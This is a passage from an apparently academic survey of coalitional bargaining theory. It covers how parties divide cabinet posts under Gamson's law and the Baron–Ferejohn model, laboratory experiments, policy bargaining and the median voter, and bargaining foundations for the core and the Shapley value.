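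In a working version, Ansolabehere and colleagues (2003) calculated these weights for parliaments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001 in which no party had a majority. They then estimated how many more posts a party gets when it is the formateur, holding its strength constant. The answer depends on how they measure strength:

| Measure of a party's strength | Formateur's bonus, in percentage points of all posts |
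|---|---|
| Share of all voting weights in parliament | 15 |
| Share of all seats in parliament | 7 |
| Share of the government's own seats | About 0 |

A bonus of 15 points is worth about two ministries in a typical government with 15 posts. The estimate is still 14 points when Ansolabehere and colleagues leave out every government led by the largest party, so the bonus isn't just an advantage of being the largest party. But the bonus is only a third of the 45 points the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts.

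The model also doesn't account for the roughly one extra ministry that each party in the government gets, beyond what its voting weight and any formateur's bonus would give it. This may be because ministries can't be split, or because parties think every partner should have at least one.

In 36 of these parliaments, three parties had equal voting weights. The formateurs got 63% of the posts on average, close to the 67% that the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts. Ansolabehere and colleagues apply Gamson's law to voting weights, so it predicts an even split, and they treat the 63% average as evidence against it.

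However, Gamson's law could produce a similar figure when applied to seats. The largest party in these parliaments had 44% of the seats on average, the second largest 39% and the third 12%. Under the law, a party with 44% would get 53% of the posts in a coalition with the second party and 79% in a coalition with the third. The average of 63% is therefore consistent with Gamson's law, though it rules out a general rule of even splits.

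Although the three largest parties had equal voting weights, the largest led the government in 26 of the 36 cases, the second largest in nine and the third in one. They therefore had unequal access to the formateur's bonus.

### Why posts might follow seats

#### Demands instead of offers

In Morelli's (1999) model of demand bargaining, the parties take turns, and each states only the share it wants for itself. As soon as the demands of a majority add up to no more than the surplus, those parties can make a deal.

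In the example with 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, the large party gets 3/4 in any coalition it joins and its small partner gets 1/4. The four small parties could form a coalition and take a quarter each, so none of them will accept less from the large party. If a small party asks for more than a quarter, the large party has a reason to choose another partner.

These shares match the votes that each party brings to the coalition, and the first party to speak has no advantage. But the large party does much better overall than with random proposers. In the version that Fréchette and colleagues analyze, a party with more votes tends to speak earlier, and the large party is left out only if it speaks last, which has a 1-in-35 chance. Its expected share of the surplus is therefore 73% instead of 43%.

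Demand bargaining can't fully explain Gamson's law, because it predicts shares proportional to voting weights instead of seats. If three parties have 45, 45 and 9 seats, it predicts an even split in every two-party coalition. Under Gamson's law, a 45-seat party governing with the 9-seat party would get 83% of the posts.

The cabinet data don't fit the model well either. A minimal winning coalition has just over half of the total voting weight, so a member's share of the coalition's weight is nearly twice its share of the total. Each percentage point of total voting weight should therefore bring a member almost 2 percentage points of the cabinet posts, but Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate 1.12.

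#### Pacts before an election

In *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, Carroll and Cox (2007) suggest that parties agree to proportional shares before an election to give each other a reason to campaign hard. Suppose two allies expect to win 40 and 20 seats and to share 15 ministries. If they divide the posts by bargaining power, the smaller party may gain no more ministries by winning extra seats. Under a proportional deal, winning 10 more seats would raise its share from 5 ministries to about 6.4.

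Carroll and Cox found that Gamson's law holds for governments based on public pre-election pacts, while bargaining power matters more in other governments. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it does not explain why parties without a pact would also divide posts roughly in proportion to seats.

#### The value of a post

A count of cabinet posts treats the prime minister's job as equal to any other. Laver and Hunt's survey of experts found that the prime minister's job is by far the most valuable, usually followed by the finance and foreign ministries. Since the formateur often becomes prime minister, a count can hide the formateur's advantage.

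When Ansolabehere and colleagues count the prime minister as three posts, the formateur's bonus rises from 15 to 25 percentage points. Giving the prime minister extra weight also changes Warwick and Druckman's results. Partners then get 0.86 points for each point of the government's seats and formateurs get 0.99, so formateurs now get more per seat than their partners. The apparent size of the formateur's advantage therefore depends partly on how much a researcher thinks the post of prime minister is worth.

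#### Policy first, posts later

Cutler et al. (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, compare Ansolabehere and colleagues' claim that expected payoffs are proportional to voting weights with their claim that the formateur gets much more than its share. Both can be true, because the first describes what parties expect before the formateur is known and the second describes the result afterwards.

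Cutler et al. use a single model to estimate both which parties enter government and how they divide the posts. They conclude that bargaining theory helps to predict which parties enter, but that those parties then divide the posts according to a norm of proportionality. They explain this by arguing that the parties do their hard bargaining over policy, before they divide the posts.

### Unequal votes in the laboratory

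Experimenters can vary votes and procedures separately, which is rarely possible with real governments. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) had groups of three students divide $30 under the Baron–Ferejohn rules. Each student had 33 votes in some groups, while in others the three had 45, 45 and 9, but any two students could pass a proposal in both cases.

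The extra votes made little difference. When experienced students with 45 votes proposed and formed a two-person coalition, they kept 57% on average, compared with 55% for proposers in groups with equal votes. Under Gamson's law they would always have chosen the student with 9 votes and kept 83%.

In *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004), three students with 2, 2 and 1 votes divided $50 by making demands. In one treatment, students with two votes took home only half of what they won, as though they had to share it with a colleague. An even split of the $50 then gave the one-vote student twice the take-home pay of a two-vote partner, so fairness concerns would push the split towards Gamson's law. One-vote students got 42% in two-person coalitions at first, and their share rose with experience to 46%, closer to the 50% predicted by demand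 bargaining than to the 33% predicted by Gamson's law.

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a similar pattern in a five-player experiment by Maaser and colleagues. Inexperienced players responded to differences in the number of votes even when these didn't change which coalitions could win, but the effect was weak among experienced players.

#### One large party and four small ones

In *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli had groups of five divide $60. One member of each group had three votes and the other four had one each. Some groups made full proposals and others made demands. Payoffs did not shrink after a failed round. The table gives average shares for inexperienced students in minimum winning coalitions.

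| | Proposals: predicted | Proposals: observed | Demands: predicted | Demands: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large party moves first: its share | 86% | 72% | 75% | 64% |
| Small party moves first and joins the large one: small party's share | 57% | 47% | 25% | 36% |
| Small party moves first and joins three small ones: its share | 57% | 32% | – | – |

Results under the two procedures differed much less than predicted. For a small party that moved first and joined the large one, the observed gap was 11 percentage points, compared with a predicted 32.

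Small proposers chose the large party as their partner about 70% of the time, instead of the predicted 25%. This was a good choice, because one partner with three votes accepted much less than three partners with one vote each did combined. A player who wants a reasonable amount of money can be satisfied with half of the $60, but three such players can't each get half.

To test this explanation, Fréchette and colleagues ran another treatment in which the player representing the large party kept only a third of the party's winnings. This doesn't change the equilibrium, but the large party's average share as a partner rose from 53% to 72%, and small proposers chose it only 39% of the time.

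The votes also help explain why proposers kept less than predicted. In groups with equal votes, a partner should accept $12. The average student was willing to accept about $13.40, but some wanted much more, and a proposer couldn't tell who they were. So a proposer would have earned the most by offering each of two partners $17.57. Proposers offered $17.75 on average.

### How another process can look like Gamson's law

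Random proposals can produce proportional shares on average even when no single agreement is proportional. In the Baron–Ferejohn equilibrium, when the large party forms a coalition with one small party, it has 3/4 of the coalition's votes but gets a share of 6/7 if it proposes and 3/7 if the small party does.

The large party proposes 3/7 of the time. A small party proposes the other 4/7 of the time and chooses the large party in a quarter of those cases, which is 1/7 of the time overall. The large party is therefore the proposer in 3/4 of the coalitions that include it. It receives 6/7 when it proposes and 3/7 when a small party chooses it, so its average share in these coalitions is (3/4)(6/7) + (1/4)(3/7) = 3/4, as Gamson's law predicts.

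Browne and Franklin compared parties' cabinet posts with their seats without separating formateurs from partners. Fréchette and colleagues applied this method to simulated players and found a slope of 1.01 when the players followed the Baron–Ferejohn equilibrium and 1.09 when they followed the demand model. The method doesn't distinguish the two models because parties with more votes propose more often and so collect the proposer's bonus more often.

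Ansolabehere and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the formateur's bonus separately. Fréchette and colleagues applied the same method to data from simulated players and from students. The results below pool groups with equal votes and groups with one large party.

| Data | Effect of voting weight | Formateur's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated players, proposals | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Simulated players, demands | 1.78 | 0.00 |
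| Inexperienced students, proposals | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Inexperienced students, demands | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Experienced students, proposals | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Experienced students, demands | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| Cabinets in 14 countries | 1.12 | 0.15 |

The method easily separates the two kinds of simulated players. It doesn't clearly separate the two groups of inexperienced students, one of which gave up some of the proposer's advantage in its game while the other gained a small first-mover advantage. The estimates for cabinets resemble those for both groups of students, so a significant formateur's bonus isn't enough to show that governments form through proposals.

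Fréchette and colleagues conclude that such regressions are unlikely to reveal which procedure real parties use. Their results for experienced students are more encouraging, since the effect of voting weight was 0.75 with proposals and 1.80 with demands. Party leaders are experienced negotiators, so these results may be the better comparison. But only two students played the large party in the experienced demand sessions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

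Regressions can also favour Gamson's law by testing only half of it. Gamson argued that a formateur would choose the winning coalition that left it the largest share of the payoff, and that the partners would divide the payoff in proportion to their votes. Most researchers take the coalition as given and test only the division.

In the three-person demand experiment, Fréchette and colleagues found that a partner's payoff was 0.58 points higher for each additional percentage point in its share of the coalition's votes. When they also required the partner to be the one that Gamson's theory predicts, the effect fell to 0.16, and demand bargaining fitted the data better.

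## Bargaining over policy positions instead of money

Parties forming a government also have to agree on what it will do, and Cutler et al. argue that they bargain hardest over this. On a question such as the tax rate, each party has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and likes other policies less the further they are from it. The outcome applies to everyone, so a proposer can't take something from one party and give it to another.

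Suppose three parties, L, M and R, have ideal points at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. M is the median because it has as many parties to its left as to its right. Under majority rule, M's ideal point beats every other policy, because M and R prefer it to anything on its left, and M and L prefer it to anything on its right. Duncan Black's median voter theorem, set out in 1958, extends this result to any odd number of parties with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each party likes policies less as they move away from its ideal point in either direction. The core, the set of policies that no majority can improve on, is therefore the single point 0.5 in this example, whereas it is empty when three people divide a dollar by majority rule.

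The median voter theorem compares policies two at a time and leaves out who proposes them. *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem* (Cho and Duggan, 2003) points out that the theorem doesn't show that strategic parties would end up at the median. For example, L might propose 0.3 and bet that M would rather accept than wait.

### How far a proposer can move the policy

In *A Bargaining Model of Collective Choice*, Banks and Duggan (2000) extended the Baron–Ferejohn model from dividing money to choosing policies, with any number of issues and any voting rule. The model assumes concave utility, meaning a party never prefers a gamble to the average of the policies the gamble might produce. Banks and Duggan prove that a stationary equilibrium always exists. With a single issue, the policies that can pass converge to the core as the parties become more patient, and they coincide with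 it when the parties are perfectly patient.

In the three-party example, let each party's utility be 1 minus its distance from the policy, and let a round without agreement be worth 0 to everyone. Each party proposes with probability 1/3. Let d be the greatest distance from 0.5 that M will accept.

1. L proposes the leftmost policy that M accepts, 0.5 − d, and R proposes 0.5 + d. M proposes 0.5.
2. Before the draw, M therefore expects an average distance of 2d/3, for a utility of 1 − 2d/3.
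3. M is just willing to accept distance d if 1 − d = δ(1 − 2d/3), which gives d = 3(1 − δ)/(3 − 2δ).

At δ = 0.9, d is 0.25, so L proposes 0.25 and R proposes 0.75. L can't get a better deal by turning to R, who expects a utility of 0.5 from the next round and so rejects anything to the left of 0.45. At δ = 0.99, d is only about 0.03. (When δ is 0.75 or less, L and R can simply propose their own ideal points.)

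When parties divide money, the proposer keeps its advantage even if the others are patient. A patient party that refuses a third of a dollar can expect only a third again, because the next proposer may leave it out. When they bargain over policy, L and R want to move it in opposite directions, so each needs M's support. If M refuses a policy at distance d from 0.5, the average distance in the next round is only 2d/3, because M has a one-in-three chance of proposing 0.5 itself. If M barely minds waiting, it will therefore refuse any policy noticeably far from 0.5.

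The patience this requires depends on the number of parties and their positions. The table shows the greatest distance from 0.5 that the median party will accept.

| Parties | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 101, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 101, with 50 at 0, one at 0.5 and 50 at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

In the polarized group, the median proposes only once in 101 rounds on average, and all other proposals come from the extremes. Even at δ = 0.99, the median accepts a proposal of 0 or 1, because a better offer is too unlikely to be worth waiting for. A veto player in a large group has the same problem. When the parties are spread evenly, the median does better because it can wait for a proposal from one of its neighbours.

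### Why threats don't work on a line

Stationarity matters much less in bargaining over policy than over money. When patient parties divide a dollar and can react to past offers, almost any division can be an equilibrium. Cho and Duggan show that when parties bargain over positions on a line, every proposal that can pass in a subgame perfect equilibrium without randomization approaches the median's ideal point as patience grows, regardless of what has happened before. Some of these equilibria involve delay, but patient parties lose almost nothing by waiting.

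The punishments that support unequal divisions of money work only if a majority gains from carrying them out. Two of the three parties would defeat a proposal of 0.5 only if they expected something better later. But any policy to the left of 0.5 is worse for both M and R, and any policy to the right is worse for both M and L. A gamble over policies on both sides doesn't help, because with concave utility no party prefers the gamble to getting the average policy for certain.

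The proof requires every party to keep at least some minimum chance of proposing, whatever has happened so far, so it doesn't cover a fixed rotation. It also requires the parties to vote one after another, with some chance that the median votes first and the others then alternate between the two sides.

### When failure keeps the old policy

A legislature that can't agree on a new tax rate usually keeps the old one, which some members may like. Banks and Duggan (2006), in *A General Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, therefore assume that the existing policy, the status quo, stays in force until a proposal passes. They find that a moderate status quo leads to moderate proposals.

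Suppose the status quo is 0.3 and δ = 0.9, with the same three parties. If M refuses a proposal, M now spends another round with a policy 0.2 away, rather than a round with a payoff of zero. M will accept a policy at most 3(1 − δ)/(3 − 2δ) times as far away as the status quo, or 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so L proposes 0.45 and R proposes 0.55. If the status quo were 0.5, no other policy could pass.

A moderate status quo restrains a proposer less when the parties are dividing money than when they are choosing a policy. *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* (Banks and Duggan 2003), an earlier version of the article, analyzes the Baron–Ferejohn model with an equal split as the status quo. Each partner then needs 1/n to vote yes. In a group of five at δ = 0.8, this lowers the proposer's share only from 0.68 to 0.6, because the proposer can still take the shares of the two parties it leaves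 out.

Moderation on a line also requires that M has some chance to propose. If R makes every proposal and the status quo is 0.3, R can propose 0.7, which M likes exactly as much as 0.3. If M refuses, R will make the same proposal again, so M's patience makes no difference. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found this result in an older model of agenda setting, and Banks and Duggan show that it still holds when bargaining can go on indefinitely.

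A higher quota turns the core from a point into an interval. Suppose five parties at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 need four votes to change the policy. If the status quo lies between 0.25 and 0.75, no four of them agree on a direction, so it stays. At a status quo of 0.3, three parties prefer 0.5, but the other two block it. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel calls this gridlock. In Krehbiel's model of US lawmaking, a bill needs three fifths of the legislature to overcome a filibuster, plus either the president's consent or two thirds of the legislature to override a veto.

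Banks and Duggan suggest a lesson for election design. If δ is a legislator's chance of re-election, a large enough incumbency advantage should produce moderate policies. But in the polarized group of 101, even a 99% chance of re-election would leave legislators at the extremes free to propose their own ideal points if failure to agree were worth nothing.

In all of these models, bargaining ends when a proposal passes. David Baron showed in 1996 that if each new policy instead becomes the default for later bargaining, policy on a line still converges to the median in the long run.

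### More than one issue

Now suppose the parties must settle two issues at once, such as taxes and immigration, and that their ideal points form a triangle with sides of length 1. If a policy isn't on the straight line between two parties' ideal points, those two parties can find another policy they both prefer. No policy lies on all three sides of the triangle, so some pair can always improve on the current policy and the core is empty. With more parties, majority rule has a core only if the ideal points balance precisely around a single point, which almost never happens.

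The bargaining model still gives an answer. Let utility again be 1 minus distance, with failure worth 0 and δ close to 1. In a symmetric stationary equilibrium, the proposer picks one of the other two at random and proposes a policy on the line between them:

- The proposer is 0.375 from the policy and gets 0.625.
- The partner is 0.625 from it and gets 0.375.
- The excluded party is 0.875 from it and gets 0.125.

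The average is 0.375, so the partner has no reason to refuse. Six policies are possible, each with a one-in-six chance, and the one adopted depends on who proposes and whom the proposer chooses. Greater patience brings the possible policies closer together on a line, but not here. At δ = 0.9 the proposer gets a policy 0.336 from its ideal point, only slightly closer than when δ is near 1.

Before the draw, all three parties would prefer the centre of the triangle, which is worth 0.423 to each of them. The party drawn as proposer can get more than that. But because the centre is available, there is always some proposal that everyone would accept, so the proposer never gains by letting a round fail. Banks and Duggan prove a general version of this for risk-averse parties, and for parties that can make even limited transfers. Delay is then possible only if the status quo is in the core, so with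 several issues the first proposal should almost always pass.

Even when a core exists, parties bargaining over two issues may not reach it. Banks and Duggan describe five parties, one at the centre of a square and one at each corner, with the centre as both the status quo and the core. Each party's loss is the fourth power of its distance from the policy. If each corner is 1 away from the centre, a corner party's loss is 1 at the centre, 4 at a neighbouring corner and 16 at the opposite one. In one equilibrium, all five parties propose the centre. But if δ is at least 0.75, there is another in which each party proposes its own ideal point and it passes. A corner party votes for its neighbour's ideal point because the next proposal might come from the opposite corner.

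### Combining policy with money

Money can undo the median legislator's advantage even when there is only one policy issue. In *Coalition and Party Formation in a Legislative Voting Game* (Jackson and Moselle 2002), legislators choose a point on a line and divide a budget at the same time. In every stationary equilibrium, more than one policy might pass, and there is some chance that the winning coalition excludes the median. Coalition members need not hold adjacent positions on the line. Legislators prefer to propose policy and money together rather than separately, and they can gain by forming parties.

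A party that cares strongly about policy can spend money to get the policy it wants, but caring strongly can also weaken its bargaining position as a partner. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, study a budget that can pay for public goods, which benefit everyone, or for projects that benefit particular districts. They find that when partners value public goods highly, the proposer may provide less of them and keep more money for its own district.

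*Coalition Formation in a Legislative Voting Game* (Christiansen, Georganas and Kagel, 2013) tested Jackson and Moselle's model by having groups of three students choose the location of a bus stop by majority vote. The students' ideal points were 0, 33 and 100, and each student started with 600 tokens. For every unit of distance between the stop and their ideal point, the player at 0 paid 1 token, the median player at 33 paid 3, and the player at 100 paid 6. In half the sessions, the groups also had 100 tokens to divide. Payoffs didn't shrink after a failed vote.

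Without the extra tokens, the equilibrium location is 33 no matter who proposes. With them, the player at 100 should propose 83 and give all 100 tokens to the player at 0. Compared with a location of 33, the player at 0 loses 50 from the extra distance but receives 100 tokens, for a net gain of 50. The proposer gains 300, while the median player loses 150 and can't prevent it.

The table covers accepted proposals from the last nine of 15 games.

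| Proposer's ideal point | No tokens: predicted location | No tokens: observed | No tokens: proposals that passed | Tokens: predicted location | Tokens: observed | Tokens: proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 29 | 50% | 17 | 36 | 81% |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 62% | 50 | 34 | 80% |
| 100 | 33 | 62 | 38% | 83 | 88 | 61% |

When groups had tokens to divide, the average location moved from 38.8 to 49.8, and the share of groups that agreed in the first round rose from 63% to 77%. The students' total payoff rose by 133 tokens, 33 more than the experimenters added. That extra gain depends on the costs in this experiment, since moving the stop towards the player who cares most about it reduces the total cost of distance.

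The results without tokens fit the median voter theorem poorly. The players at 100 often proposed locations far from 33, and more than a third of their proposals passed, although a median player who lost nothing by waiting should have refused them.

The average location with tokens matches the prediction almost exactly, but the individual proposals don't. As predicted, the players at 100 usually bought the support of the player at 0 and bypassed the median player. The median players were predicted to join with the player at 100, but they mostly chose the player at 0 and kept the stop near 33. In equilibrium they do about equally well with either partner, but if they always chose the player at 0, that player would expect more and demand more for its vote.

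Coalition partners also divided their gains more equally than predicted, as they do in most experiments with money alone. Christiansen and colleagues estimate from the votes that proposers in all three positions would have earned more by giving one partner an equal payoff than by making the equilibrium proposal, because students rejected equilibrium proposals too often.

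## When coalitions produce different amounts: bargaining foundations for the core and Shapley value

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, every coalition with enough votes divides the same surplus. In many other negotiations, the amount depends on who takes part. A joint venture of three firms, for example, may earn more than one of two. The characteristic function v(S) gives the amount that each coalition S can produce, as long as that amount doesn't depend on what outsiders do. The parties bargain over which coalition to form as well as how to divide what it produces.

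Economists have used models of this kind to pursue Nash's idea of deriving cooperative solutions from explicit negotiations. Okada (2014), in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, distinguishes two aims. One is to design rules under which self-interested parties reach a chosen solution. The other is to find out whether a realistic negotiation would reach it. If not, Okada argues, the solution loses its relevance.

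### When does everyone join?

Suppose A, B and C make 1 together, any pair makes 0.8, and a party alone makes nothing. Each round, a random draw picks a proposer, who names a coalition and a division. If the other members accept, the game ends and outsiders get nothing. All three parties are very patient.

1. If only pairs form, each party expects 0.8/3, or 0.267, before the draw. This is also the price of its consent.
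2. A proposer with one partner pays 0.267 and keeps 0.533.
3. Adding the third party would cost another 0.267 but raise output by only 0.2, so the proposer leaves it out.

So a pair forms and 0.2 is lost. Before the draw, all three would have preferred a deal that included everyone and gave each of them 0.333.

If a pair produces only 0.6, all three parties join. Each party then expects 0.333, so leaving one out would save the proposer 0.333 but reduce output by 0.4.

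The same comparison works for n parties with equal chances of proposing. If everyone always joins, each party expects v(N)/n, where N is the whole group. A proposer who keeps only the s members of some smaller coalition S saves δv(N)/n on each of the other n − s parties, but loses v(N) − v(S) of output. Including everyone is therefore best if, for every S,

v(N) − v(S) ≥ δ(n − s)v(N)/n.

As δ approaches 1, this becomes

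v(S)/s ≤ v(N)/n.

No smaller coalition may make more per member than the whole group. This is also exactly the condition for an equal division to be in the core, because a coalition of s members can improve on equal shares only if it makes more than s × v(N)/n. Okada proved the result for random proposers in 1996. If returns diminish, this condition becomes harder to satisfy as the group grows. For example, when ten parties make 1, an eleventh has to add at least 0.1.

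For three equal parties, the condition is that a pair makes no more than 2/3. Okada (2012), in *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games*, shows that only pairs form if a pair makes 3/4 or more. If a pair makes between 2/3 and 3/4, proposers randomize between forming a pair and including everyone. Suppose a pair makes 0.7, so a third party adds 0.3. A proposer would have to offer the third party 0.333 if everyone always joined and 0.233 if only pairs formed. Proposers include everyone two thirds of the time, which makes the required offer exactly equal to the 0.3 that the third party adds.

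Better outside options can therefore hurt everyone. When the output of every pair rises from 0.6 to 0.75, each party's expected payoff falls from 0.333 to 0.25.

These results assume that the first agreement is final. Once A and B have paired up, all three parties could gain by bringing in C and sharing the extra 0.2. Okada notes that the outcome is efficient if the parties can renegotiate, so the predicted loss applies mainly to deals that are hard to reopen.

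### When the first party to refuse proposes next

*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) studies the other common rule, under which the first party to refuse makes the next proposal. Okada's review reports that patient parties all join and share equally under the same per-member condition.

The two rules differ when the condition fails. A party that can refuse an offer and then propose must be offered nearly what a proposer gets. If pairs make 0.8, the two members then get about 0.4 each, instead of 0.533 and 0.267 under the other rule. According to Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, equal and patient parties whose offers are acceptable form the coalition with the highest output per member. The table compares the two rules.

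| Output of each pair | Random proposer: chance that everyone joins | Random proposer: expected loss | First refuser proposes: chance that everyone joins | First refuser proposes: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 0.1 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 0.2 |

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that agreement can be delayed. Suppose any two of B, C and D make 1 together, while A makes 0.5 with any one of them. A larger coalition makes only what its members could make by splitting into pairs, so all four make 1.5. A proposes first, and parties that agree leave while the rest keep bargaining. B, C and D will each refuse anything below about 0.5, because whoever refuses can propose to another of the three and split 1. Giving a partner that much would leave A with nothing. A does better by making an offer that somebody refuses, waiting for two of the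 three to leave, and splitting 0.5 with the one who remains.

This can't happen when proposers are chosen at random because, as in the Baron–Ferejohn model, the minimum amounts the parties will accept never add up to more than the group can produce. When the first party to reject a proposal makes the next one, these amounts can add up to more than the group can produce. In the example, they add up to about 1.75.

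Chatterjee and colleagues show that the payoffs of an efficient stationary equilibrium approach a point in the core as the parties become more patient. Such an equilibrium exists for patient parties if the game is strictly convex, meaning that a party adds more to a coalition the larger the coalition already is. This condition is stricter than necessary for three equal parties. It requires a pair to make less than 0.5, but all three join whenever a pair makes at most 2/3.

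### One employer and two workers

When parties are unequal, equal division is often outside the core. Suppose an employer and either worker can make 0.9 together, all three can make 1, and no other coalition can make anything. This is close to the earlier market with one buyer and two sellers, except that the second worker adds 0.1. In the core, neither worker gets more than 0.1, because the employer and the other worker can make 0.9 without that worker.

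Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, define their solution as the core division with the largest product of payoffs. Here it gives each worker 0.1 and the employer 0.8. They study random proposers when only one coalition can form, and show that if an efficient stationary equilibrium exists as the parties become more patient, its payoffs must approach this solution. Okada's formulas show how that happens in the example:

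| δ | Chance that one worker is left out | Employer's expected payoff | Each worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.660 | 0.120 |
| 0.95 | 62% | 0.727 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 0.784 | 0.101 |
| Near 1 | Almost 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 |

At δ = 0.9, a second worker costs 0.108 and adds only 0.1, so nobody includes one. When the parties are more patient, a small risk of being left out is enough to hold a worker's price down to 0.1. In *Coalitional bargaining games with random proposers*, Okada (2011) finds the same pattern for an employer and any number of workers. Involuntary unemployment can occur, but it disappears when the parties are patient enough. If parties differ in patience or in their chances of proposing, an efficient equilibrium gives a weighted version of the Nash solution that lies in the core.

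A nonempty core doesn't guarantee an efficient equilibrium, and Compte and Jehiel identify what else is needed. In Okada's three-party classification, which assumes each party is equally likely to propose, a nonempty core is enough for patient parties to include everyone almost surely. The extra conditions therefore start to matter with four parties.

Ray and Vohra (2025) also extend Nash's solution to negotiations in which coalitions, and not only individuals, can walk away.

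### Procedures that lead to the Shapley value

In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996), a randomly chosen party proposes how to divide everything that the parties still present can produce together. The proposer can't choose a smaller coalition, and everyone present must accept. If anyone refuses, the same parties try again with probability ρ. With probability 1 − ρ, the proposer drops out with nothing and the others continue.

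To win consent, proposer i must offer each other party ρ times what that party expects now, plus 1 − ρ times what it would expect without i. This leaves i with ρ times its own expected payoff, plus 1 − ρ times the amount it adds to the others' output. Averaging over all possible proposers, ρ cancels, and party i expects

Party i's expected payoff is (1/n) × [v(N) − v(N without i) + the sum, over every other party j, of i's expected payoff if j had dropped out].

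In the example, the employer and a single worker would get 0.45 each. The employer therefore expects (1 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.633, and each worker expects (0.1 + 0.45 + 0)/3 = 0.183. These are the Shapley values, and every player's proposal approaches this division as ρ approaches 1.

The workers get nearly twice as much as in the core. The employer and one worker together get 0.817. They could make 0.9 on their own, but the rules don't let them, because any agreement needs the consent of everyone present. A smaller group affects the bargaining only because it is what would remain if somebody dropped out.

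Faruk Gul reached the Shapley value in 1989 by a different route. Parties meet at random in pairs, and one of the two offers to buy the other's resources. A party that sells leaves with the money, and the buyer carries on with both sets of resources. If meetings follow one another quickly, each party to a sale gets what it expected beforehand plus, on average, half the gain from the sale. The example then gives these payoffs:

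| First meeting | Employer | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and A | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Employer and B | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| A and B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

Workers do better here than in the core because one worker can buy out the other, as in the third row. Shapley had this kind of collusion in mind with the glove traders.

The result requires every pair that meets to want a deal, but some pairs may prefer to wait. Suppose all three parties make 1 together, A and B make 0.8, and no other coalition makes anything. The Shapley value gives A and C 0.533 in total. If they merged, they would face B on equal terms and get only 0.5, so they would rather wait. Gul therefore needed a condition on the game, called value additivity. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, study a similar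 game that can be solved by working backward from the last round. They find that value additivity isn't enough in that game but that a related condition is. This condition, "no positive value-externalities", roughly means that a merger must not help the parties outside it. The example violates it, because a merger of A and C would raise B's payoff from 0.467 to 0.5.

### More than one equilibrium

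These predictions are useful only if the equilibrium payoffs are unique. Eraslan proved that stationary payoffs are unique when the surplus is fixed and agreement requires less than unanimity. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, shows that uniqueness can fail when coalitions produce different amounts, even with three parties and immediate agreement.

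In Evdokimov's example, A makes 1 alone, B and C make 2 each alone, any pair makes 2.5, and all three make 5. A makes 15 out of every 16 proposals and is impatient (δ of about 0.70). B and C rarely propose but are very patient (about 0.98). A always proposes that everyone join. There are three equilibria, which differ in what B and C do when they propose:

| | B and C stay alone | B and C do each half the time | B and C include everyone |
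|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A's consent | 2.217 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Price of B's or C's consent | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Cost to B of adding A and C | 3.017 | 3 | 2.9 |

Adding A and C raises B's output by 3, so B's choice is the best one in each column. If B and C are expected to include each other, both receive a share more often, and their prices rise. A then has to pay more whenever it proposes, and its price falls by more than C's rises. B therefore pays less in total to include both A and C, which supports the expectation that B and C include each other. At least three equilibria remain after small changes to the numbers.

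The example depends on A and C being complements for B. Adding either one alone raises output by only 0.5, but adding both raises it by 3. If A's price rose too high, B would drop C as well. Evdokimov proves that stationary payoffs are unique if agreement is always immediate and the characteristic function satisfies M♮-concavity. This condition is equivalent to gross substitutes, which means that a rise in one party's price never leads a proposer to drop another party whose price hasn't changed.

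The condition always holds in three-party games where any two parties can form a coalition but no party can act alone. It also holds for governments whose surplus comes from assigning parties to the ministries where they contribute most. Under these conditions, if a party becomes more productive in every coalition, its expected payoff rises, but by no more than the increase in its productivity.

### Leaving out productive members

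Even when payoffs are unique, the wrong parties may end up in the coalition. Casas, Gonzalez-Eiras and Loeper (2025), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneously Productive/Destructive Legislators*, add productive members to the Baron–Ferejohn model. A coalition that meets the quota divides a fixed amount Y, plus η for each productive member it includes. Productive members might help draft a bill or carry it out smoothly in their districts.

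Suppose Y = 1, η = 0.1, three of five legislators are productive, and the quota is three. When δ is close to 1, a proposer must give about 0.280 to a productive partner and 0.180 to any other. A productive partner adds 0.1 to what the coalition makes but must receive 0.1 more, so proposers are indifferent between the two types and choose at random. They include each productive member 59% of the time and each of the others 36% of the time. The average coalition makes 1.20, while a coalition of the three productive members would make 1.3.

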